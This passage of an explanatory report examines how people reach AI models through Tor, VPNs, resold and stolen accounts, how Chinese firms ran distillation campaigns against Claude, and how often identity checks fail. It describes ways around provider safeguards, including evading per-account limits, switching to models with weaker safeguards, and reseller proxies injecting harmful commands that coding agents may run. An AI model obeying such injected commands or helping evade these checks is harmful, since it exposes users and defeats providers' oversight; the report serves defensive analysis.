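Thereallo thought the purpose was reasonable but the hidden method was a strange choice. Schmalbach, another developer, called it "covert route fingerprinting" rather than proven spyware. Malwarebytes, a security company, objected that developers who give Claude Code access to their files and command line don't expect it to contain a hidden channel. Anthropic had a practical reason to keep the marker secret, since a reseller that knew about it could easily remove it. But it stayed secret for only about three months, and honest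 users now have reason to wonder what else the program reports.

### What others can learn in four cases

The table compares four ways of using an AI service. An anonymous account here means one that the provider has never tied to a legal name. The local network includes whoever runs the Wi-Fi and the internet company behind it. The comparison holds only if the user's computer is secure, because an employer or government that controls it can read the prompts directly.

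| Case | The provider | The local network | A government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous account without Tor | The user's address, device, prompts and any phone number | Visits to the AI service, with their times and sizes | The same visits, from the internet company. With the provider's records, probably the user's name and stored prompts |
| Anonymous account over Tor | The exit relay's address, the prompts and any phone number | Use of Tor, with times and sizes | Use of Tor. With the provider's records, stored prompts and possibly a name |
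| Verified account over Tor | The user's name and prompts, but not their location | Use of Tor, with times and sizes | Use of Tor. With the provider's records, the user's name and stored prompts |
| Verified account over a VPN from an unsupported country | The user's name, prompts, VPN server and perhaps clues to their real location | Use of a VPN, with times and sizes | Use of a VPN. With the VPN operator's records, possibly the destination. With the AI provider's records, the user's name and stored prompts |

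In the first case, the user is anonymous mainly to the AI provider. The local network can't read the prompts, which are encrypted, but it can usually see that they are going to ChatGPT or Claude. If police obtain the IP address and the time of a request from the AI provider, the user's internet company can usually tell them which household was using the address.

An anonymous account over Tor breaks that link, but the user can easily restore it by mistake. Logging in once without Tor leaves a home IP address in the account's history. A CV pasted into a prompt can also reveal the user's name, as can a phone number. *De-anonymisation attacks on Tor* (Karunanayake, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) reviews many technical ways of identifying Tor users. For example, someone who can watch both the user's connection and the exit relay's may be able to identify the user by matching the timing of the traffic.

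In the third case, Tor hides little from the provider but still protects the user from local surveillance. Suppose a journalist with a verified account is using Claude to sort through leaked documents. Her internet company, employer and government can tell that she uses Tor, but not that she uses Claude or when she uses it. Anthropic says it discloses verification data to outsiders only when valid legal process requires it, and her government may have trouble getting a valid order against an American company. Tor gives her much less protection if the US government is investigating her.

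A user who connects through Tor or a VPN may still reveal their location during the identity check. Anthropic's check can involve taking a selfie with a phone, which has its own internet connection that may not go through Tor or the VPN. NIST also tells checkers in its guidelines to look for blocklisted proxies, so a company that follows them might reject a check made over Tor.

Using Tor can itself attract attention. In 2013 a Harvard student emailed a false bomb threat through Tor over the university's Wi-Fi. According to the FBI's affidavit, the university's logs showed that the student had used Tor shortly before the emails arrived, and the student confessed when questioned. Governments can also block the network. *How China Is Blocking Tor* (2012) found that Chinese filters interrupted visits to the Tor Project's website and made the network hard to reach.

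A VPN gives a user in an unsupported country similar protection against the local network, but not against the VPN operator. Verifying their identity with a passport may reveal the country that the VPN was hiding.

A passport shows nationality, not location. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that Russian passport holders had lost their accounts after verifying, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the New Zealand subscriber lost the account without breaking any rule about location.

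Chinese passport holders have had mixed results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one user Anthropic approved on October 31 and banned after a second review on November 12, the day an updated regional policy took effect. Others kept their accounts. This suggests that Anthropic weighs a passport together with other signals, although the reports come from users who may have left out relevant details.

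### Who uses Tor

Websites were blocking Tor users well before today's AI chatbots existed. In *Do You See What I See?*, Sheharbano Khattak and colleagues (2016) scanned the internet from Tor exit relays and from ordinary computers and compared the responses. According to *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019), they found that at least 1.3 million IP addresses refused connections from Tor and that 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked it. Some sites blocked Tor deliberately, while others had automatic filters that blocked everyone on a relay because of one person's abuse. The figures are a decade old and cover only outright blocks on first contact, so they miss sites that let Tor users see the home page but not log in.

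In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries* (2020), Eric Jardine, Andrew Lindner and Gareth Owenson tried to estimate how many people use Tor for harmful purposes from data they collected at relays where users enter the network. They treated visits to hidden services, which are sites that exist only inside Tor, as a rough sign of illicit use because these sites host a disproportionate amount of it. On an average day in an average country, about 6.7% of Tor users connected to hidden services. The share was 7.8% in countries that the think tank Freedom House rates "free" and 4.8% in those it rates "not free".

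The Tor Project objected that the BBC, the New York Times and Facebook also run hidden services, to help readers get around censorship. The measure can also miss malicious users, since people can commit fraud on ordinary websites. It is not a reliable estimate of how many Tor users are malicious, or even an upper limit. It is also of little use for studying access to AI, because ChatGPT and Claude are ordinary websites and their users would all be counted in the other 93%.

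Evidence of how Tor users behave on ordinary sites is more relevant. Wikipedia tries to stop them from editing, but thousands of their edits have got through. *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* found that these edits were similar in quality to those by newly registered users and other unregistered users, although editors reversed them more often. This weakens the assumption that most Tor users are vandals, but it doesn't show that they would behave the same way with an AI model, because people who edit an encyclopedia may be unusually well-meaning.

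### Whether to block or serve these users

A provider can easily block Tor using the public list of its exit relays, and doing so loses it few customers. Blocking Tor keeps out some spammers and banned users trying to return, and the provider avoids unknowingly serving people in excluded countries through Tor.

Blocking Tor and VPN connections is least effective against the people a provider most wants to stop, because they can pay for a residential proxy or buy access from a reseller. An honest user who fears local surveillance may have no safe alternative. VPN users include office workers and people who started using one after age-check laws took effect, so banning VPNs altogether would affect many more people than banning Tor.

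The break-even rule for identity checks also applies to blocking. Suppose that one Tor user in 100 is malicious, a hundred times the share in the earlier example, and that nine in ten malicious users get in another way when blocked. If each honest user loses access worth $20, blocking is worthwhile only if each malicious user would otherwise do about $20,000 of harm. These numbers are invented, but a malicious user would probably do far less harm than that with an ordinary chatbot, and may do far more with a model that can break into company networks.

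This favours serving Tor users at the lowest tier, limiting how much each account can do, and requiring an identity check for gated capabilities. *TorPolice* (2017) proposed a system that lets a website set such limits for Tor traffic instead of blocking it all. The highest tiers can reasonably be stricter, and OpenAI's list of approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber already rules out ordinary use of Tor.

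Regional bans are harder to reconcile with this approach, because Tor hides the user's country even from a provider that doesn't want their name. A phone number and a payment card from a supported country are only partial substitutes for knowing the user's location, because they show where someone has an account. A provider that has to exclude a whole country from even its weakest model therefore has a stronger reason to refuse Tor than one that only wants to prevent abuse.

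## How much access flows through shared, resold and stolen accounts?

People whom a provider refuses to serve or keeps banning can use somebody else's account. By September 2026, a security company had found more than 80,000 servers set up for this purpose, and Anthropic had traced about 190 million exchanges with Claude to Chinese AI companies that it refuses to serve. Neither number gives the share of all AI use that passes through other people's accounts, and the providers don't seem to have published that figure.

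### Sharing, splitting, reselling and stealing

The simplest arrangement is a shared login. The users usually know each other, so the account holder could normally tell the provider who they are.

Strangers can also split a subscription. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, while API customers pay for the amount of text processed, so a subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays much less per request. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes sellers who divide a $200-a-month Claude plan into quotas for several customers. SOCRadar, a security company, counted 21,725 stars for a free subscription-splitting program on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars work like bookmarks, so the count shows interest more than use.

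An access reseller does this with many accounts at once and sells its own keys. Some middlemen only handle the payment. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* describes services that accept cryptocurrency without asking for identification and fund a genuine account with an AI provider for the customer. The provider can still monitor how the account is used, but it can trace the payment only as far as the middleman.

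When a key is stolen, the customer it belongs to hasn't agreed to share access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hackers, probably linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Other people search for badly configured servers that give access to a company's AI account. SecurityWeek reported that the monitoring company GreyNoise recorded 80,469 sessions of such searching in 11 days from late December 2025, but the count doesn't show how many succeeded.

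| Arrangement | Who uses the account | What an identity check on the account establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared login | People the account holder knows | The account holder's identity |
| Split subscription | Strangers who each pay for a quota | The identity of the subscriber, who may not know the others |
| Access reseller | Many customers, spread over many accounts | Identities with no connection to the customers |
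| Paying middleman | Usually one customer | Possibly the customer's own identity, if the provider asks for a selfie |
| Stolen key | A thief, or a reseller's customers | The victim's identity |

These arrangements overlap, since a reseller's pool can include split subscriptions and stolen keys.

### Why the provider sees only the reseller

When a customer sends a prompt, the reseller's server forwards it to the AI provider using the credentials of an account from the pool. The provider therefore sees a paying account and the server's IP address, and receives only the prompt from the customer.

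The customer's next prompt may go through a different account, which scatters one person's work across several account histories and mixes it with other people's. This weakens the provider's best evidence of intent, which is what a user does over time.

Anthropic found one account that more than a dozen unrelated customers were using through a reseller. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application for research on poxviruses in about an hour. Anthropic doesn't say that this scientist meant harm, and the application came from a laboratory with high-containment facilities. But a provider trying to check the laboratory's credentials would have found only a randomly generated email address.

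### What resold access costs

Resellers usually charge about 1 yuan (14 US cents) for usage that costs a dollar at Anthropic's official prices, and Qian puts the typical discount at 70–90%. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 resellers and found larger discounts, with a median of 97.8% at the cheapest and 94.1% at the tenth cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or less than two cents per dollar. These are advertised prices, so the real discount is smaller if the reseller substitutes a cheaper model or counts more text than the customer used.

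Part of the supply comes from promotions. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) described a service that advertised cheap Claude access funded by the $100 bonus credit for Amazon Bedrock accounts. Sellers also use free trials, student and company discounts, and other customers' unused quotas. Some pay with stolen cards or dispute the charge after using the service. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from outright fraud.

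Few sellers run the whole business themselves. Some merchants supply cards and phone numbers, others register accounts in bulk, and pool operators combine the accounts and sell capacity to resellers. According to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026), 15 of the 26 commercial sponsors of one popular reselling program sell access to AI models, seven sell residential proxies and two sell AI accounts. When a provider bans a reseller's accounts, the reseller can buy more from the same merchants.

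Bans still cost resellers money. Let P be the price of a subscription, k any extra cost of opening the account, V the value of the use it allows at API prices, and s the share of the month before the provider bans it. If the seller uses the allowance evenly over the month, the cost of each dollar's worth of use is

(P + k) / (V·s)

Suppose a $200 subscription allows use that would cost $2,000 through the API. If the account lasts all month, the seller pays 10 cents per dollar of API use and can profit by selling it at 14 cents. If the provider bans the account halfway through, the seller's cost rises to 20 cents and the seller loses money. To break even, the seller needs the account to last about 71% of the month, or 21 days. An identity check that added $30 to the cost of each account would raise this to about 82%, or 25 days. The $2,000 and $30 are invented, but the example shows that a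 check can make resold access more expensive even if sellers always find a way to pass it.

The calculation doesn't apply to every reseller. A stolen key costs the reseller little or nothing, and a reseller that also sells its customers' prompts can afford to lose money on access.

Customers in China mostly pay through WeChat or Alipay. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) surveyed 100 resellers and found that 40 also took cryptocurrency, mainly stablecoins, which track an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Payments from wallets that Chainalysis suspects are linked to China rose above normal in the days after American companies launched new models. Customers may have been hurrying to try them, but Chainalysis says its data can't confirm the cause. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in showing that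 the trade depends on cryptocurrency.

Resellers also need ways to pay the AI providers. China Money Network's *The Interplay Between AI, Crypto, and Illicit Transactions Revealed* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Economist, describes debit cards that draw on a cryptocurrency wallet. Some card companies ask for no identification, and some advertise this as an advantage. These cards can carry a Visa or Mastercard logo, so an AI provider may be wrong to treat a working card as a sign that a bank has checked the customer.

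### How many resellers there are

The largest count comes from Team Cymru, a company that sells data about internet threats. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 servers belonging to resellers in eight days of internet scanning data, as Markovic reported in September 2026. The count later passed 80,000. All but 58 of the first 10,867 ran one of two free programs for sharing AI accounts, which is presumably how the researchers recognised them.

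The researchers kept searching as the count rose from 10,867 to over 80,000, so the rise doesn't mean that the market grew more than sevenfold. One reseller may run many servers, and Qian notes that some Chinese developers have built private versions to protect their data, so the number of servers isn't the number of businesses. The first 10,867 servers were spread over 457 networks, none of which hosted more than about 11% of them. An AI provider therefore can't block most resellers by refusing traffic from a few hosting companies.

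Team Cymru also studied one cluster in the United States, where more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 reseller servers, or about 13 addresses per server. Users at those addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7 over eight days in late August. At 13 addresses per server, 80,000 servers would serve about a million addresses. This estimate is very rough because the cluster may have been unusually busy, some customers use several resellers, and a whole office can share one address.

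The researchers could not see the prompts or answers, but they found 17 servers that sent traffic straight to Anthropic's API and uploaded about 58 times as much data as they downloaded. Markovic reports that this volume could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. Ordinary programming would also produce this pattern, because a coding tool sends much of the project with every request and may get back a few changed lines. A company training its own model on Claude's answers would probably want longer answers. Team Cymru gave the servers' addresses to the AI companies, which can compare them with their own records.

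Research papers offer a rare measure of how common resold access is within a defined group. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the German research centre CISPA, examined papers from two large AI conferences held in 2024. It found 92 projects whose published code called a language model through an API, and 21 of these, nearly a quarter, used at least one reseller. The team then traced the resellers' addresses through other public code and identified 17 services and 187 papers that used them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where providers restrict access. Researchers who publish their code may not be typical customers, but they had no obvious wish to hide what they were doing.

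Accounts differ on who the main customers are. In April 2026 a White House memo warned that Chinese organisations were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to copy American models. Qian argues that the memo and Anthropic's early warnings misread the market, in which students, professors, hobbyists and working programmers outnumber a few AI laboratories. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that engineers and academics in China said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. The two accounts can both be true if most customers are ordinary programmers but a few companies generate much of the traffic.

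### The distillation campaigns

Anthropic published its first detailed figures in February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. Together they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

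The companies reached Claude through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the campaign harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

After accusing Alibaba in June, Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese companies in September. Alibaba's was the largest Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Moonshot had over 23 million in the same months, and DeepSeek had 12.1 million in two weeks of July. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, had over 3.4 million in 17 days, and Xiaomi had over 400,000 in 20 days. Anthropic gave no totals for SenseTime and MiniMax.

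For some campaigns, Anthropic's figures are detailed enough to calculate an average per account.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | About 670 in all |
| Alibaba on its busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 that day |
| Zhipu's extraction of Claude's reasoning, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 a day |
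| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Customer requests that Moonshot passed to Claude, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Fewer than 6 a day |

The averages hide differences between busy and idle accounts, but they show why a limit on each account does little. An organisation can get around the limit by using more accounts. A limit of 100 exchanges a day would not have affected Xiaomi's average account or Moonshot's. It would have stopped Alibaba from reaching its peak with 3,500 accounts, but Alibaba could have reached it with 30,000, and one reseller was already running over 20,000 in February. A programmer who uses a coding agent could easily hit the same limit, because each step the agent takes may need a new exchange.

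Patterns across accounts are more revealing. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts partly because they shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and act against all of them together, but even this may only interrupt a campaign. When Anthropic banned the first of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts, which had nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

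A limit on each person would be harder to evade than a limit on each account, but only if each account belonged to a different real person who hadn't rented out their identity.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the accused companies and has long supported restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. It attributed the campaigns to these companies using evidence such as IP addresses and request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders haven't seen most of this evidence. Apart from the accused companies and their suppliers, only Anthropic could have counted the exchanges.

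### The American agencies' warning

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and judged that the Chinese government probably knew. They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, which is a much stronger claim than saying the companies used it.

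The agencies' list includes StepFun, which Anthropic's does not, but leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The advisory covers several American providers, so it doesn't simply repeat Anthropic's report. But much of its evidence presumably came from the AI companies, so the two documents may not be independent evidence.

The advisory describes companies that buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. If a provider blocks one route, the companies' software automatically switches to another, such as a cloud platform or an aggregator. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs that the agencies gave AI companies, including accounts whose activity never drops at night and new subscriptions that reach their maximum use almost immediately. A legitimate business that runs automated jobs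 around the clock would also show the first sign.

The agencies recommend stronger identity verification and closer monitoring of individual subscriptions that are used as heavily as a company would use them. They also suggest quietly sending suspected distillers to a weaker model, or varying the answers to make them less useful for training, so that distillers aren't alerted that they need new accounts. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would pay for one model and unknowingly get a worse one.

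Alibaba had not responded to Anthropic's accusations by the end of September, according to China Money Network. It is unclear whether the other companies have responded. Congress is considering penalties for foreign distillers and the businesses that supply them with accounts.

### Whether buyers get the model they pay for

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 resellers they had identified, choosing them for their popularity and range of models. They bought access to eight OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models from each reseller, for 24 tests in total. None involved Claude. They sent each service a set of questions designed to bring out differences between models, then compared the answers with those of known models.

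Eleven of the 24 services matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right model poorly. In a trial with known models, the method wrongly flagged an honest service only 3% of the time. If it worked equally well here, the 11 would include less than one false alarm on average. Two resellers' GPT-5 looked like GLM-4, a small open-weight model from Zhipu. But in four of the 11 cases, the match was a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, which careless routing or an error in the method may explain better than fraud.

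A service could also pass the test and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model, but they scored only about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The three scores were almost identical, so the resellers may have shared a supplier or a faulty setting. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

They don't extend these results to the other 14 resellers. *KBF* tested 28 services with a different method and different models, and found substitution in seven, a lower rate. Buyers evidently face a real risk of getting the wrong model, but the size of that risk depends heavily on the reseller and the model.

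The problem also affects people who have never bought resold access. Of the 187 papers that used these resellers, 116 had been peer reviewed. In one of Zhang and colleagues' safety tests, Google's Gemini scored 0.90 for harmfulness under a particular attack, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. A researcher who tested Gemini through a reseller would have concluded that it resisted the attack better than it did.

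### What happens to buyers' prompts

A reseller can read every prompt it forwards, and Okta's *Free tokens for sale* warns that the reseller could sell or accidentally leak this data. Programmers' prompts are especially valuable because they contain source code, business plans and sometimes passwords. They also record which of the model's answers worked, so they make good training material.

Several Chinese developers have said that resellers' real profit comes from selling these records, and that they offer cheap access only to attract customers. In spring 2026, Qian could not verify that resellers were systematically selling the records. Collections of Claude's reasoning of unclear origin were circulating on Hugging Face, but they could have come from other sources.

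Anthropic has since described two cases. SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude bought from data vendors. The vendors got them from intermediaries that recorded their users' conversations. MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company with no visible link to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concludes that its purpose was to collect training data. That is an inference, but a company that sells AI models would otherwise have little reason to leave out its own.

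Some resellers may attack their customers. ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security* summarises a study of 28 paid and 400 free services that forward AI requests. Nine inserted harmful commands into the answers, and 17 accessed login details that the researchers had planted as bait. One service could empty a cryptocurrency wallet. Only a small share of the services did these things, but a harmful command can do serious damage if a coding agent runs it automatically.

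In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned developers about privacy breaches and illegal data trading by resellers, as Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*. The ministry probably also objects to Chinese companies sending their code to American models, whether or not they use a reseller.

Buyers often can't find out who runs a reseller. Zhang and colleagues found that the operators of 15 of the 17 resellers disclosed no verifiable identity, and that four of the 17 had closed by the time they wrote the paper. Someone who buys resold access to avoid showing Anthropic a passport is therefore probably giving their prompts to a stranger.

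Even customers who chose a Chinese model could lose their privacy this way. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work and kept them for training. One Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person from cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The request reached Anthropic, an American company, which described it in a public report.

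### What has changed since identity checks began

Signs of resale can now trigger the identity check that Anthropic introduced in April 2026, and the company bans accounts that fail. It hasn't said how many suspected resellers' accounts it has checked or how many passed.

The volume of distillation that Anthropic has reported rose after April. Exchanges attributed to DeepSeek rose from 150,000 in the February report to 12.1 million in two weeks of July, and those attributed to Moonshot rose from 3.4 million to 23 million in three months. This doesn't show that the checks failed, because Anthropic may have become better at detecting campaigns, the periods differ in length, and the volume might have risen even faster without the checks. Team Cymru's traffic data come from August, so they can't be used to compare traffic before and after April.

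A record of resellers' prices over time would help, because a check that made accounts scarcer should raise the price of resold access. Lenhard's prices cover only one point in time, in June, but they show that access was still very cheap two months after the checks began.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform had sent their requests through the United States and used a zero data retention service to hide the content. Its operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had asked for documents for any of these accounts.

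Strict vetting of a small number of customers looks more effective. Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or the preview that preceded it, both of which it had kept from the general public. All seven companies targeted models on general sale. But Anthropic's report would not include attempts it failed to detect, and resellers also have few accounts to buy or steal when a model has few customers.

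A model's own safeguards can also divert an attacker without any identity check. Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, which was on general sale, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they thought both had weaker safeguards.

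## How well do identity checks stop determined people?

An identity check can fail in four ways. The provider may accept a forged identity, or a real one that the user has stolen, borrowed or rented. Someone may pass the check honestly and then sell the account. Or the verified person may misuse the model themselves.

| Failure | Whom the provider's records name | Would a better document check help? | What else might help |
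|---|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | Nobody real, or a real person with the wrong face | Yes | Comparing the details with the issuer's records |
| Real identity, stolen | The victim | Only if the document is on a list of stolen ones | A better match between the selfie and the portrait |
| Real identity, borrowed or rented | A willing helper | No | A limit on accounts per person |
| Verified account, sold later | The seller | No | Security keys and repeated selfies |
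| Verified person who misuses access | The right person | No | Monitoring what the account does |

No AI provider seems to have published how often each failure happens, but forged documents are probably not the main problem. In attacks on US government benefit programmes, fraudsters were about four times as likely to use stolen identities as invented ones, according to Socure figures reported by Biometric Update. However, Socure sells identity checks, and people who want welfare payments may behave differently from people who want a chatbot.

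Governments also use other people's identities. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 300 American companies. Employers usually learn much more about a new hire than an AI company learns about a customer.

Fraudulent accounts have also passed the check at Login.gov, the US government's shared sign-in service. Cruz Cain (2026), in *Identity Verification*, told Congress that the service's anti-fraud team had found signs of fraud in a group of suspicious accounts. These accounts had passed a level of checking that can involve a driver's licence and a selfie, much like the checks at OpenAI and Anthropic. Cruz Cain didn't say how many accounts there were, so this case doesn't show how often the check fails.

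### Independent tests of documents and selfies

Identity checks accept some fakes and impostors and refuse some genuine people. Neither error rate means much without the other, because a system that refused everyone would never let in an impostor.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has run the most detailed public tests. It separately tests the document check, the comparison of the selfie with the photo on the document, and the liveness check, which determines whether a real person is in front of the camera rather than a printed photo, a screen or a mask.

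In the first round of tests, DHS tested 12 document systems on 1,000 real state ID cards and 1,000 fakes, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Arun Vemury, who directs the department's biometrics centre, told Nextgov (*DOGE allies want more online identity verification despite its mixed efficacy*, 2025) that the error rates were "quite large" and that DHS withheld the detailed results to avoid helping criminals.

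The selfie comparisons went better. Nine of the 16 systems matched genuine people more than 99% of the time, and 63% of systems rejected more than 99.99% of random impostors. But impostors with the same demographic profile as their victim succeeded ten times as often as random ones, and a thief with many stolen licences would pick one belonging to someone who looked similar.

DHS also looked at how the parts would work together in 3,024 combinations. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use, according to SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). SAIC's researchers work on these tests with DHS, and the company also sells testing services. Many of the combinations probably contain a weak part that no careful buyer would choose, so 46% isn't an estimate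 of how many Claude users pass. Errors still add up across parts. If each of three parts accepts 90% of genuine people, and their errors are unrelated, only about 73% get through all three.

DHS published more results from a second round in 2025. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reported that only one of seven document systems met the minimum standard for both kinds of error. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* gives the vendor's own scores, which are consistent with those of the best system. Ten of 16 systems met the minimum for comparing faces, but three refused more than half of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. For liveness, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness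 detection effectiveness highly variable* reported that only one of the 12 passive systems, which ask nothing of the user, stopped enough attacks.

| Part of the check | System in the 2025 tests | Fakes or impostors accepted | Genuine documents or people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Document | The system that refused the fewest real IDs | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Document | The system that refused the most real IDs | Over 10% | Over 97% |
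| Selfie comparison | Paravision | Under 0.01% | Under 0.08% |
| Liveness, passive | Paravision | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |
| Liveness, with actions by the user | Idemia | 3.3% | 4.8% |

The document check is the weakest part of an identity check, and it is the only part that can catch a fake licence with the forger's own photo on it.

These error rates apply to one attempt, and a determined person can make several, so a system that stops 99% of fakes may stop a much smaller share of the people who use them. If the attempts are independent, a system that accepts 13.8% of fakes has a 77% chance of accepting at least one of ten. For a system that accepts 0.88%, the chance is 8.5% with ten fakes and 59% with 100. Real attempts aren't independent, because a system that catches one fake will probably catch others like it, and the provider can block the device. But a reseller needs only an occasional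 success, since one verified account can serve a dozen customers.

DHS tested the parts of identity checks in a laboratory. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, by Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, reports tests of five complete commercial products for the General Services Administration's equity study, in which 3,991 people used their own phones. The products refused 10.5%, 14.3%, 14.6%, 15.8% and 53.1% of these genuine users. One product refused Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than other participants. The study included no impostors, so we can't tell whether the product that refused more than half its users was better at catching fraud. It also left out people who gave up partway, who might have had even more trouble.

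Lighting explains some of the difference between results in the laboratory and at home. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial liveness checks on 634 volunteers. The vendors had set their systems to refuse about 1% of genuine users. In office lighting, seven of the nine systems refused fewer than 3% on all three phones tested. Four stayed below 3% when volunteers took their own selfies with an automatic app, and only one did in dim light. One system made no errors in office lighting but refused 66% of iPhone users in dim light.

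A provider can respond to such results by making its check more lenient, but that usually lets in more impostors. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published how often their checks reject legitimate users or accept impostors. DHS and the equity study didn't name vendors in their results, so it isn't known how well Anthropic's contractor Persona would have done.

### AI-generated documents and faces

The DHS liveness tests mostly covered things that an attacker can hold up to a camera, so they provide little evidence about injection attacks, in which the checking software receives fabricated images instead of the camera's. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that European standards for identity checks now call for independent tests of whether a system detects injection. The paper's experiments used harmless stand-ins for attacks,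 so they can't show how often real attacks succeed.

Testing of AI-generated documents is no more advanced. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on fake IDs, found no common framework for testing a system against both physical and digital fakes. A detection competition at a 2025 biometrics conference showed that fake ID cards were still hard to catch, according to Biometric Update. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that a website was selling realistic images of IDs for $15, and that one of them had passed the check at a cryptocurrency exchange. One success doesn't show how often such images pass, but the price suggests that making a picture of a document is no longer very difficult.

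Checking a passport's chip defends well against AI-generated documents, because an image model can draw a convincing passport but can't produce the issuing country's digital signature. An attacker would need a genuine passport, and would have to either imitate its owner's face or get the owner to help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's camera-based checks don't appear to have this protection, and neither would a check of ordinary American driver's licences, which lack such a chip.

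Better chips and cameras would not stop rented identities, sold accounts or dishonest customers. Researchers have hardly measured these problems for AI, but there is a longer record of identity checks for phone numbers, company registration, online comments and age limits.

### The price of a phone-verified account

Many websites verify new users by texting them a code to enter. Businesses with racks of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them to other people. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index that tracks what these businesses charge for more than 500 platforms in every country. The researchers identified 17 sellers and focused on the ten with the most traffic. They calculate the index from four of them at a time.

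In the year to July 2025, the average price of verifying a fake account was $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. Requiring ID at an earlier step, such as buying a SIM card, can therefore make a fake account many times more expensive, although other differences between the countries may also affect the price.

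When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Much of the difference is because platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers. At 26 cents a try, a verified account would cost about $1.24 using the first seller and 29 cents using the second.

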